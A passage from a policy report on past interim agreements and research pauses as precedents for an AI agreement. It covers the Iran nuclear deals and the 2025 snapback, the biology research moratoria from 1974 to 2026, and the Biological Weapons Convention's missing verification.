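The deal's treatment of the 20% oxide had a similar weakness. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Near 20 Percent Stock* pointed out that the deal eliminated one chemical form of the 20% material while increasing the other, the oxide. Iran had promised not to build equipment to reverse the conversion, and the deal's extensions required it to turn part of the oxide into fuel.

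### Whether the powers conceded enrichment

Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, called the interim deal "an historic mistake" on the day it was concluded. In remarks published by Iran Watch as *Excerpts from Prime Minister Netanyahu's Remarks on Iran* (2013), he objected that the leading powers had accepted enrichment in Iran for the first time, against Security Council resolutions, and had given up hard-won sanctions for "cosmetic" concessions. He wanted a final agreement to dismantle Iran's military nuclear capability.

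The text gave him some grounds. It stated that the comprehensive agreement would "involve a mutually defined enrichment programme", with limits "for a period to be agreed upon". Iran therefore knew before the main talks began that it would keep some enrichment and that the limits on it would end.

American officials replied that they had not recognised any right to enrich. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) gives its members a right to peaceful nuclear energy, but the US government did not believe this included enrichment. The British and French foreign ministers agreed, but Russia's foreign minister said that the deal acknowledged Iran's right. The negotiators had chosen words that each government could explain to its own public, and they added that nothing was agreed until everything was agreed.

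The American reply was legally sound, but the critics were right that the powers had in practice given up the demand for zero enrichment. The Iranian deal settled a central term of its successor in advance, whereas the American–Soviet missile freeze of 1972 had stated that its limits would not prejudice a later treaty.

This concession probably made the comprehensive agreement possible. Iran had built most of its centrifuges while under orders to stop, and there is little evidence that it would have dismantled them all for any relief on offer. The powers gave up a demand that Iran had not met despite years of sanctions, but they did so at the start, before Iran had accepted any permanent limit in exchange.

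### Limits that ended one by one

The negotiators finished the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action on 14 July 2015, nearly 20 months after the interim deal. Six days later the UN Security Council unanimously endorsed it in *Resolution 2231* (2015). The interim terms stayed in force until Adoption Day, 18 October, when the new agreement took effect and both sides began preparing to carry it out. Most of the nuclear limits ran from Implementation Day, 16 January 2016, after inspectors had confirmed Iran's first large cuts. The powers lifted the main sanctions the same day.

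The agreement went much further than a freeze. It cut Iran's centrifuges by two-thirds and its enriched uranium by 98%, as the American ambassador said in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). Its main limits had the following end dates.

| Limit | Length | End date |
|---|---|---|
| UN controls on trade in major conventional weapons | 5 years | October 2020 |
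| UN controls on missile technology | 8 years | October 2023 |
| Security Council resolution, including snapback | 10 years | October 2025 |
| No more than 5,060 centrifuges enriching, all of the oldest type | 10 years | January 2026 |
| Enrichment to no more than 3.67% | 15 years | January 2031 |
| No more than 300 kg of enriched uranium gas, or its equivalent | 15 years | January 2031 |
| No enrichment at Fordow | 15 years | January 2031 |
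| Monitoring of key centrifuge parts | 20 years | January 2036 |
| Monitoring of uranium from the mills | 25 years | January 2041 |
| Iran's pledge never to seek nuclear weapons | permanent | none |

The limits lasted for different lengths of time because the two sides compromised. Iran said it needed large-scale enrichment to fuel future power stations. The powers wanted to tie capacity to Iran's practical needs, which were small because Russia supplied the fuel for its only power reactor. The agreement therefore let the programme expand over time, as Iran's needs might grow and as inspections gave other governments more confidence in it.

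The order also made technical sense. After ten years Iran could have begun replacing its old centrifuges with faster ones, but for another five years it would have had very little enriched uranium to feed into them. Monitoring lasted longest because it guarded against a secret plant, which would need uranium and centrifuge parts. Inspectors who had tracked both for decades would be more likely to notice if some were missing.

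Even the ten-year limit loosened gradually. After eight years Iran could start building up to 200 centrifuges a year of each of two advanced types, but it would have to leave out the rotors, the parts that spin, and store the machines under the inspectors' watch. The deal's limits therefore did not all end on one day, as New START's did.

A few restrictions could end before their scheduled dates. If the IAEA reached its "broader conclusion", a formal finding that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use, the UN controls on weapons and missiles would end at once. This was a relaxation condition, and the deal named the IAEA to decide when the parties had met it. The condition did not apply to the caps on centrifuges and uranium, and the IAEA never reached the conclusion.

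### Delay or permission

*Iran Nuclear Agreement* (Katzman and Kerr, 2015) listed the time limits on the deal's restrictions among the features that raised questions in Congress about whether it could achieve its aims. Opponents argued that Iran only had to wait until the 2030s, when it could run an industrial enrichment programme in full compliance with the agreement and use it to make material for a bomb quickly. Other governments would by then have lifted their sanctions and would have no breach to justify restoring them.

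Supporters answered that the deal gained time that was otherwise unavailable. When the talks began, American officials estimated that Iran could make enough material for one weapon in about two months, and they aimed to extend this to between six months and a year. Iran would still be bound by the NPT's ban on nuclear weapons after the caps expired. It had also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, and to seek its ratification.

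The opponents read the text correctly. The preface describes a "gradual evolution" towards a commercial enrichment programme, and the deal promised that Iran would eventually be treated like any other NPT member without nuclear weapons. But permission for civil enrichment is not permission for a bomb. Without an agreement, Iran would have faced no working limits even in 2015, so the deal was better than no deal for as long as it lasted.

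More seriously, the deal included no plan for what would follow it. Ministers were to meet every two years to review progress, but they could act only by consensus, and nobody was required to negotiate new limits before the old ones ended. The 1972 freeze had at least required "active negotiations".

The agreement broke down long before the nuclear caps were due to end, so their end dates were never tested. The dates still did some damage, because President Trump gave them as one of his reasons for leaving the agreement.

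### How snapback worked

Restoring UN sanctions would normally take a new Security Council resolution, which Russia or China could veto. The negotiators turned this around by making the Council vote on whether to keep the sanctions lifted. The procedure had five steps:

1. A party that believed another was breaking the agreement took its complaint to a Joint Commission of all the parties, which had 15 days to resolve it.
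2. If that failed, foreign ministers had another 15 days. A three-member advisory board could give a non-binding opinion, usually during the same period.
3. The Joint Commission then had up to five days to consider the board's opinion.
4. A party that was still dissatisfied could notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance".
5. The Council had 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the relief. If it did not, all six earlier sanctions resolutions would apply again.

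No government could block the process by refusing to propose a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, because the Council's president then had to propose one. Any permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto it. The default therefore favoured the party making the complaint, and Russia and China had agreed in advance that they could not use their own vetoes to stop the sanctions returning. To reassure companies, the deal exempted contracts signed while the sanctions were lifted from retroactive penalties.

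Snapback protected only against Iranian violations. If the United States broke its promises, Iran could complain and then stop complying, but it could not make the United States restore sanctions relief. Iran had also made the largest cuts to its nuclear program at the beginning, while much of the American relief consisted of waivers that a later president could stop renewing. Under the interim deal, the two sides had exchanged small steps, which kept their risks closer to equal.

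### The American exit and Iran's breaches

In 2017 inspectors were still finding that Iran kept within the main limits, according to a United Nations report. In May 2018 Trump nevertheless withdrew the United States from the agreement and reimposed American sanctions. Iran's president, Hassan Rouhani, promised to stay in the agreement as long as Iran kept receiving its economic benefits, according to the Congressional Research Service. European governments wanted to preserve those benefits, but companies that traded with Iran now risked losing access to the American market.

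Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019 and stopped carrying out its nuclear commitments altogether in February 2021. According to the IAEA's account in the United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025), Iran then enriched uranium to 60%, against a limit of 3.67%, and accumulated nearly 50 times the permitted stock. It also installed more centrifuges, and more advanced ones, than the agreement allowed.

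The United States made the first attempt at snapback in 2020, after it had left the deal. It argued in a letter to the United Nations that Resolution 2231 named it as a participant and that leaving a non-binding political arrangement could not change this. Most of the Security Council disagreed and took no action. The American reading had some support in the resolution's wording, but it would have let a government abandon its own obligations and still enforce those of the other side.

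### Snapback in August and September 2025

Britain, France and Germany had started the dispute procedure in January 2020 but had not taken it to the Security Council. The power to trigger snapback would expire with Resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025. The last step took 30 days, so they had to start it by mid-September.

New talks between the United States and Iran began in April 2025, but they stopped in June, when Israel and Iran fought a 12-day war and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. The three European governments offered to extend the resolution if Iran resumed cooperation with inspectors, addressed concerns about its uranium and returned to serious negotiations. They judged that Iran had not done so, and on 28 August they notified the Council.

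The vote to continue the relief failed, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A resolution needs nine votes in favour, so nobody had to use a veto. Russia and China proposed a six-month extension to allow more talks, but the Council did not adopt that either. The sanctions returned on the night of 27 September.

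The expiry date had given the Europeans leverage over Iran, but it also forced them to choose between using the penalty and losing it. Without the deadline, they could have kept the penalty in reserve while talks continued. A sunset clause on a penalty can make governments use the penalty sooner than they would like.

### Two views of the law

Iran, Russia and China hold that the snapback was void. Iran argued that the Europeans could not enforce the agreement because they had failed to keep their own commitments, and that they had never completed the dispute procedure of 2020. Russia maintained that the Joint Commission had never decided to start that procedure. In their view, Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, and the sanctions ended with it.

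The Europeans relied on paragraph 11 of the resolution, under which a participant only has to notify the Council of what it "believes constitutes significant non-performance". They also noted that the agreement's coordinator had confirmed in 2020 that the dispute procedure had started.

The Europeans have the better case on the wording. The resolution only "encourages" the parties to use the agreement's own procedures first, and it does not require the Joint Commission's consent for snapback. Their opponents' best argument is that, under the annexed agreement, a complaining party is expected to describe its efforts to exhaust those procedures. The Europeans began the procedures in 2020, which weakens that objection, though more than five years passed before they went to the Council.

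UN officials told member states that the earlier resolutions applied again, but Russia said there was no basis for re-establishing the committee that had overseen the sanctions. Russia and China could not veto the return of sanctions under snapback, but they could still refuse to enforce sanctions they considered unlawful.

Under the interim deal, inspectors could account for Iran's uranium enriched to 20% to the nearest 0.1 kg. By 18 October 2025, the IAEA had no information on the state of Iran's enriched uranium. In November it called for a new agreed framework to ensure that Iran's nuclear programme was peaceful, but none was in place when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026.

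## Temporary halts to biological research, 1974 to 2026

Scientists and the US government have halted risky biological research several times since 1974 without a treaty. The first halt, on some kinds of genetic engineering, ended on schedule after seven months, and safety rules replaced it. Influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in 2012 but continued it for a year. In 2014 the US government stopped funding experiments that could make certain viruses more dangerous. It expected to write new rules in less than a year but took more than three. In May 2025 it ordered a new suspension of similar research.

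### The letter of July 1974

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the result, called recombinant DNA, in bacteria. They used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, so an altered strain might escape and spread. Scientists at a 1973 conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to consider the danger. A committee led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg replied with an open letter in the journal *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974).

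The letter asked scientists everywhere to join its eleven signatories in putting off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would attach DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The signatories asked colleagues only to think carefully before using other animal DNA. They acknowledged that their concern was based on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

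The halt was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. The letter did not specify who would judge when this condition was met, but it called for an international meeting in early 1975, which gave the halt a date for review. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to set up a committee to write guidelines.

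Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. They had several reasons to comply. Some of the signatories were giving up the chance to do the experiments first. The halt was narrow and likely to be short, most laboratories depended on public grants, and an accident might have led to strict legislation.

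Nobody inspected laboratories, however, so the claim of universal compliance can only cover work that scientists discussed openly. The Soviet Union had signed the Biological Weapons Convention but was then setting up a secret weapons programme that would use the new genetics.

### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

About 150 scientists from several countries met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, along with lawyers and journalists. *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) records that they had to decide whether the pause should end. They agreed that most experiments could go ahead if the precautions matched the estimated risk. Those precautions included secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside them. They wanted a few experiments to remain off limits.

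The Asilomar conference ended the general pause after seven months. *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu* (Grady, 2012) dates the moratorium from 1974 to 1976, because the NIH did not issue its guidelines until June 1976. In the meantime, researchers worked under the Asilomar recommendations.

The guidelines set four levels of laboratory containment and banned some experiments. Compliance is a condition of NIH funding (NIH, 2026). Despite the guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own moratorium on the riskier work at Harvard and MIT from July 1976 until early 1977. Congress considered several bills to regulate the research but passed none.

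Later evidence was mostly reassuring. In 1977 specialists in infectious disease concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become capable of causing an epidemic. Tests by NIH scientists supported this conclusion, and years of research produced no known illness from recombinant DNA. The NIH loosened the guidelines in 1978 and several more times by 1982, until most experiments were exempt or needed only basic precautions. David Baltimore, one of the 1974 signatories, helped write a proposal to make the rules voluntary, but the NIH rejected it.

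Finke's proposed AI cap would follow much the same sequence. But the parties to an AI agreement would have to agree on any changes to it, whereas the NIH could change its guidelines without any other government's consent.

The guidelines have lasted much longer than the pause. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy that would cover all biological hazards and remove some requirements for low-risk research.

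### The influenza pause of 2012

In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin made the H5N1 bird flu virus able to spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. That December, the US government asked the two journals planning to publish the results to omit details that would let others repeat the work, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012).

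On 20 January 2012 the two teams and other leading influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause. They would stop work that could make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, and would not experiment with the live viruses already shown to spread between ferrets, according to the journal *Nature*'s announcement in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012).

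The pause's only end condition was a date. Michael Osterholm, who directs the infectious disease centre CIDRAP and was on the board that advised the US government on such research, called it "overambitious" to expect an international plan within 60 days (CIDRAP, *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*). The researchers soon extended the pause so that governments could review safety and security conditions.

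The dispute over publication took up part of the halt. In February experts at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full, and the American advisory board agreed in March after seeing revised versions. Both papers were out by June. The US government also issued a policy in March on dual-use research of concern, meaning research that others could readily misuse to cause harm. The policy required agencies to identify such projects among those they funded and manage the risks (Federal Register, 2014).

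Governments disagreed on how secure the laboratories had to be. Canada required the highest level of containment for H5N1 viruses that could spread efficiently between people, while Dutch advisers thought an enhanced version of the level below was enough. In *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended*, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012) reported both decisions and argued that researchers with their own government's approval should resume work.

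The researchers ended the pause themselves in January 2013. Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues wrote in *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu* that the pause's aims "have been met in some countries and are close to being met in others". Laboratories in the United States or with US funding still had to wait for the US government's rules, which came the following month.

The original promise did not include those aims, and the same people who wanted to return to work decided that the aims had been met. The pause was real, since they waited six times as long as they had promised. But it never produced a common international standard, so each laboratory could resume under its own government's rules.

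### The funding pause of 2014 to 2017

The next halt followed accidents at US federal laboratories in 2014, one of which may have exposed dozens of workers to anthrax. In October the U.S. Government (2014) paused new funding for some gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities. The pause covered projects likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible between them through the air. An agency head could exempt work urgently needed for public health or national security.

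Government contractors with research already under way had to stop, but scientists with existing grants were only asked to pause, according to questions and answers that the U.S. Government published in November. The NIH initially identified 18 projects that the pause might affect. Computer modelling was exempt, as was work on isolated genes that did not produce an infectious virus.

The funding pause was to end when the government adopted a new policy. Officials allowed six months for expert advice and three more to write the policy. The advisory board took 19 months to deliver its recommendations, and the government took another 19 to act on them. In December 2017, NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause after three years and two months.

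Under the new framework, a panel of independent experts had to assess the risks, benefits and ethics of a proposal before the Department of Health and Human Services considered it (BioCentury's *Federal funding ban lifted for pathogen research*, 2017). This applied only to work on enhanced viruses or bacteria that were likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reported that some experts thought the framework left important questions open, such as how to publish the results responsibly. The department reviewed only a few projects in the first five years. Critics believed this was because the definition and the screening let too much through, though the reason could also have been that very little research was dangerous enough to qualify.

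### The suspension ordered in 2025

A stricter policy from 2024 combined the earlier rules and was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. President Trump ordered its replacement the day before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) called for suspending federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until the new policy was ready, and allowed 120 days to write it. The order blamed the previous administration for weak oversight at home and for funding research in China.

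On 18 June, without waiting for the new policy, the NIH gave institutions until the end of the month to check all their projects and report any that qualified, according to Elliott (2025). Reason (2025) reported that the order's deadlines had passed by September without a new policy.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late, permanently bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. A new independent body must review research that might fall into that category. Institutions that break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The White House science office must review the policy at least every four years.

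The definition is hard to apply because researchers have to predict a project's results and their effect on society. It lists seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible or resistant to treatment, and covers a project only if it could also have "significant negative societal consequences". The 1974 letter instead named types of experiment that a scientist could recognise from the plan alone. The choice between capping compute and capping capabilities in an AI agreement is similar, because developers can estimate a training run's compute from the plan but have to predict what the model will be able to do.

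The suspension continued after the policy appeared. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) stated that the suspension would end only once agencies had issued guidance and the review body existed. The policy sets two different deadlines for that guidance, 120 days (17 November) in one part and 180 days (January 2027) in another. In mid-November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of changes to research rules, still described the flagged projects as paused.

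Microbiologists object that the policy defines the banned research too broadly and will slow the response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. NTI's *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise* had raised a similar concern about the 2025 order but welcomed its attempt to prevent misuse.

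The policy also leaves gaps. It only encourages institutions without federal money to follow similar procedures. A working group will explore rules for privately funded research, although the 2025 order required a strategy for it within 180 days. Purely computational research, including the use of software to design new biological agents, is still allowed unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on a list of concern. Another government group will monitor how AI is changing biology.

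### Why three of the halts ran over

| Start of halt | What would end it | Expected length | Actual length |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1974 | better knowledge of the hazards, or ways to contain them | until a meeting in early 1975 | 7 months |
| January 2012 | a date, later replaced by safety reviews | 60 days | 1 year |
| October 2014 | a new federal policy | under 1 year | 3 years and 2 months |
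| May 2025 | a new federal policy, then also guidance and a review body | 120 days | at least 18 months |

The 1974 pause ended on time partly because Berg and his colleagues organised the meeting themselves and wanted to resume their research. In the 2014 and 2025 halts, officials decided when research could resume but lost little if the delay continued. The scientists whose work was delayed could not finish the policy for them.

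These cases suggest that a halt that continues by default can easily outlast its planned length, the opposite of what happened to New START. They are weaker evidence about an agreement between rivals, because a government that grew tired of waiting could leave an AI agreement, whereas an American virologist could not cancel the NIH's decision.

### Asilomar as a model for AI

People who want AI researchers to restrain themselves often cite Asilomar, and in 2017 a group of them met at the same site to agree on principles for AI. Sceptics reply that the biologists had a much easier task. Their field was small enough for 150 people to speak for it. Public money paid for most of the research, and two federal agencies supported the conference's report, the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. According to the version published in June 1975, there had "as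 yet been no practical application" of the techniques, so a pause cost nobody any sales. The leading AI developers, by contrast, are companies that already sell their models and compete for customers.

There was already commercial interest in the research during the pause. In November 1974, Stanford applied for a patent on a method that two of the letter's signatories, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had developed. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976, before the NIH had issued its guidelines. Companies generally said they followed the guidelines, although they were not required to.

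The reply is only partly convincing, because nobody had a product to withdraw in 1974. As competition grew, the rules became harder to follow. In 1977 a San Francisco team racing to copy the insulin gene used material that the NIH had not yet certified, and had to destroy its results and start again. An AI halt would begin under much greater commercial pressure.

The argument about size is weaker, because advanced AI is also concentrated in a few companies, which depend on even fewer chipmakers. Governments could use access to chips much as the NIH used access to grants. But a laboratory needs a new grant every few years, whereas a company can keep using the chips it already owns. Governments would need laws to restrict those chips, and the American funding pauses show how much research a halt can miss when it relies on public money.

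Asilomar also offers little help with military rivalry. Its organisers left biological weapons off the agenda, and the scientists did not have to persuade two hostile governments that neither was cheating, a problem that an AI agreement would have to address.

The biologists were also fortunate that they could study the hazards with weakened organisms in secure laboratories, and that the results justified looser rules. Tests on small AI models may be a poorer guide to much larger ones, which would make it harder to loosen AI rules in steps, as the NIH did for biology.

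## The Biological Weapons Convention and its missing verification

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) entered into force in March 1975, a month after the Asilomar conference. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but no inspectors check compliance. The convention has no end date, so it was never legally an interim agreement, but in practice its negotiators banned the weapons they could agree on and left other work for later. Article IX committed members to keep negotiating a ban on chemical weapons, and Article XII provided for a conference after five years to review how the convention was working.

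Governments finished the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993 and gave it a large inspectorate. Review conferences for the Biological Weapons Convention have met since 1980 but have never managed to add verification to it.

### Why biological weapons came first

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but let states keep them. In 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union each offered to eliminate both kinds of weapon as part of general disarmament, and for years diplomats treated them as one problem. In July 1969 Britain proposed a draft treaty on biological weapons alone.

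Chemical weapons were harder to ban. Armies had used them on a huge scale in the First World War and still held large stocks, which no government would destroy without proof that its rivals were doing the same. The United States was also using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam and did not want a treaty to forbid them. Biological weapons were slow and unpredictable and could infect the attacker's own troops, so few generals relied on them. A nuclear power could give them up without inspections because it expected to lose little even if a rival cheated. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the military to destroy its stocks of them, without waiting for a treaty.

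The Soviet Union objected that a separate treaty would reduce the pressure to ban chemical weapons. It dropped the objection in March 1971, and Article IX partly addressed it by requiring members to "continue negotiations in good faith" on chemical weapons, with a view to early agreement. Pearson's *The Fifth BTWC Review Conference* quotes the text of Article XII, which required the review conference to examine those negotiations too.

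The ban is broad. Members may hold microbes and toxins only of types and in quantities that a peaceful purpose justifies, so they may grow anthrax to make a vaccine but not to fill bombs. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that this rule, which specialists call the general purpose criterion, also covers organisms nobody has discovered yet. But it means the same fermenter can be legal or illegal depending on its owner's intentions.

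A member that suspects another of breaking the convention can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Three of the five, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, were the convention's main sponsors.

### The treaty that did follow

Article IX set no deadline, and the Chemical Weapons Convention was signed 21 years after the Biological Weapons Convention. Later events did more than the article to bring it about. Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran and its own Kurdish population in the 1980s, and in 1987 the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspections. In June 1990 Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed an accord to stop making chemical weapons and cut their stocks to 5,000 tons each, with inspectors to confirm it. The accord never entered into force, but it showed that the two countries with the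 largest stockpiles could agree on inspections before they asked others to accept them.

| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | April 1972 | January 1993 |
| Entered into force | March 1975 | April 1997 |
| Members | 189 | 193 |
| Declarations of relevant sites | requested | compulsory |
| Routine inspections | none | military and industrial sites |
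| Permanent body | a support unit of a few people | an organisation of about 500 in The Hague |

By July 2023 the chemical weapons inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. They could not prevent all cheating. Syria joined in 2013, hid part of its programme and went on using chemical weapons. But the inspectors could establish that its declaration was incomplete, which nobody has the authority to do for biological weapons.

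### What the Soviet Union hid

The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that posed as a civilian drug enterprise. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, emigrated to the United States in 1992 and estimated that the whole Soviet programme had employed about 60,000 people at its height. He had earlier run a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, which he said could make 300 tonnes of anthrax in about eight months of wartime production. These figures depend heavily on insiders' accounts, but later research has left little doubt that the programme was the largest of its kind in history.

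In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk. New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future* puts the deaths at more than 100, while American and Russian scientists who investigated in the 1990s could document 66. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States raised the outbreak in March 1980, during the convention's first review conference, but the conference had no power to send investigators. Moscow maintained its explanation until President Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992.

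Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet programme mainly from Vladimir Pasechnik, an institute director who defected to Britain in 1989. When American and British experts visited four Soviet institutes in January 1991, they concluded that the work was military, although their hosts tried to mislead them. So even a poor inspection could reveal something about a programme this large. In 1992 the American, British and Russian governments agreed on further visits, but the visits ended within a few years because the governments could not agree on access to military laboratories. Russia has still not properly declared the programme's end, according to New Paradigms Forum, and President Putin has gone back to denying that it existed.

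The lack of inspections also hurt the United States, which had disarmed but for two decades could not prove it to Soviet scientists. Alibek recalled that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind only in December 1991, when he toured the former American weapons sites and found them abandoned or converted.

### Twenty-one measures and a protocol

The third review conference, in 1991, asked a group of government experts whether verification was technically possible. In September 1993 the group, known as VEREX, reported on 21 possible measures, some on site and others from a distance. It concluded that some of the 21 would strengthen the convention. Guthrie (2025), who has reported on the convention's meetings since 2006, notes that governments have not studied the science of verification as thoroughly since.

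Compliance with the convention is hard to verify mainly because living organisms reproduce and die. Nuclear inspectors can compare the uranium entering a plant with the uranium leaving it, as they did in Iran. The same comparison means little for bacteria, because a laboratory can grow a large quantity from a single vial and destroy it before inspectors arrive. Members also have no common list of what inspectors would examine. Guthrie adds that doubling the money spent on verification would not double confidence in compliance, so governments must make a political choice about how much is enough.

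A special conference in 1994 created the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding protocol, and talks began in January 1995. The protocol would have required members to declare their most relevant sites, such as biodefence laboratories and vaccine factories. A new organisation would have visited some of these sites at random, asked about doubtful declarations and investigated alleged violations. In *Article IX*, a paper on the planned organisation, Kenyon, Pearson and Sims judged several of the draft's articles largely settled and saw "a clear political will" to finish before the review conference of late 2001.

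The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, after more than six years of talks. It made three main objections, and supporters of the protocol had a reply to each:

- The American government argued that the protocol would not catch a determined cheat, who could move a small programme to an undeclared site. Supporters answered that declarations and visits would make cheating riskier and more expensive, even if they could not rule it out.
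- It feared that visits would expose weaknesses in American defences against biological attack. Supporters pointed out that the draft let the host restrict what visitors saw.
- It worried that drug companies would lose trade secrets. Supporters replied that chemical companies already received inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which had similar safeguards.

The first objection was the strongest, because small programmes can be dangerous and the protocol would probably have missed many of them. But American negotiators had pressed for fewer and less intrusive visits, partly to protect industry, and then faulted the draft for being weak. The Soviet record suggests that visits could have been useful against a large programme, because a factory able to make hundreds of tonnes of anthrax needs equipment that is hard to explain to a visitor.

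The protocol might have failed even with American support. Frederico Meyer, a Brazilian diplomat who attended the last stages of the talks and now chairs their successor, recalled in 2024 that governments were still far apart on many fundamental issues. But the American decision ended the attempt because the Ad Hoc Group worked by consensus. Guthrie notes that several delegations wanted to carry on without the United States but that the rule prevented them. On the last day of the review conference that December, the United States proposed ending the group's mandate, and the meeting adjourned for a year.

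### What a review conference can settle

Members have held a review conference roughly every five years. A conference can agree on how to interpret the convention, ask members for information and set up further meetings, but it cannot impose new legal duties. It decides by consensus, so a single government can block any decision.

The interpretations agreed at the convention's review conferences can be valuable. Article I bans making and keeping biological weapons but does not explicitly ban using them. According to NTI, the 1996 review conference declared that the article also covers use. No government had to ratify the declaration, and the United Nations now describes the convention as a ban on use too.

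The conferences have had less success in getting members to share information. In 1986 they introduced confidence-building measures, which are yearly declarations about matters such as secure laboratories, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks of disease. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022) records that the conferences revised the forms in 1991 and 2011. They have not changed them since. Members still disagree about whether they are obliged to submit the forms.

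| Year | Declarations submitted |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 106 |
| 2024 | 113 |
| 2025, to 9 December | 117 |

The number of declarations submitted in 2025 was a record for the sixth year running, but only about 62% of members submitted one. Shearer, Potter and colleagues add in *BWC Confidence-Building Measures* that many declarations are closed to the public, that few people analyse them and that their accuracy is in doubt. A government could hide a weapons programme by leaving it off the form, and nobody would have the right to check.

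For two decades after 2001 the members mostly held discussions. The 2016 conference could not agree on a programme of work and passed the task to a smaller meeting the following year. In 2021 an American official told members that efforts to strengthen the convention had been "treading water" (*Remarks to the 2021 Biological Weapons Convention Meeting of States Parties*, 2021).

### Sixty days to agree on a report

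The 2022 review conference put verification back on the agenda. It created a working group to recommend improvements in seven areas, including verification, scientific advice and help for poorer members, and gave the group 15 days of meetings a year from 2023 to 2026, according to the United Nations (2025). The conference hoped the group would finish by the end of 2025.

At the December 2025 session, delegates worked through the chair's 29-page draft paragraph by paragraph and had reached page 21 when time ran out. Russia spoke more often than any other delegation, and Guthrie could not tell whether it cared about the wording or was trying to use up the time. The annual meeting of members the following week lasted one day instead of three because Russia objected to the rules on how observers could take part.

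The group made more progress in 2026. In February the share of agreed text rose from roughly 60% to 75%, and by the end of the August session it had reached 93.5%, counting passages that delegates had accepted only informally. The remaining disputes included trade restrictions, who could pay into a fund for poorer members, and whether future bodies should also work by consensus. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) singles out trade as deeply contested. Some members want easier access to biological technology, while exporters want to remain free to refuse sales that might help a weapons programme.

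The group's last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026. In a video message that day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres reminded delegates that the convention still has no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). In August, Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, had warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding", as CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reported.

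Agreement on the draft report would not bring inspections soon. The draft recommends that the 2027 review conference create another working group to consider verification measures. Members disagree about whether all of those measures must be legally binding. The United States has proposed that the group focus on the bans in Articles I and II, while others want it to cover more of the convention, including the promise to share technology. In December 2025, some delegates estimated that a new organisation for the convention would be at least a decade away even if negotiations on a legal instrument started immediately.

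### The offer of an AI verification system

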